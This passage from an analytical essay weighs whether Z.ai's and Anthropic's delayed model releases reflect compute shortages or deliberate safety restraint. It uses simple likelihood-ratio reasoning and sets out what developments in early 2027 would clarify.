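The evidence on Z.ai favors constraint. It continued with a smaller model and delayed the larger one, as a company short of compute would. A cautious company might do the same if it thought only the larger model was dangerous, but nothing in the public record suggests that Z.ai thought so. Tencent's expected delays weaken the comparison between firms but aren't evidence of restraint.

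Selectivity and disclosure are the best evidence that Anthropic chose to slow down. A shortage does not easily explain its 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones, and the wait applies to work that Amodei considers dangerous. OpenAI's return to training makes an industry-wide shortage unlikely, though Anthropic could have had a shortage of its own. An evaluator with the access that Anthropic has promised could check whether it had enough working chips for the postponed run in November. If it did, that would establish that the postponement was a choice, but the evaluator would also have to read the internal discussions that led to it to judge whether safety was the reason.

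Treating the five tests as independent could overstate the evidence for restraint. If they were independent and each gave a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favor of restraint, together they would raise the probability of restraint from 0.2 to about 0.48. But three of them (unused capacity, response to changed limits, and differences between firms) depend on knowing who has which chips. If one mistake about stockpiles affected all three, they might be worth no more than a single test, and the probability would rise to only about 0.35.

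Both cases should become clearer in early 2027. If Anthropic has enough chips in January and extends its delay because the safety work is unfinished, the evidence for deliberate restraint will be stronger. If Z.ai gets more compute and releases GLM-5.5 soon afterward, a compute shortage probably caused its delay. If it gets the compute, finishes the model and then withholds the weights because of what the model can do, analysts will have to reconsider that explanation.
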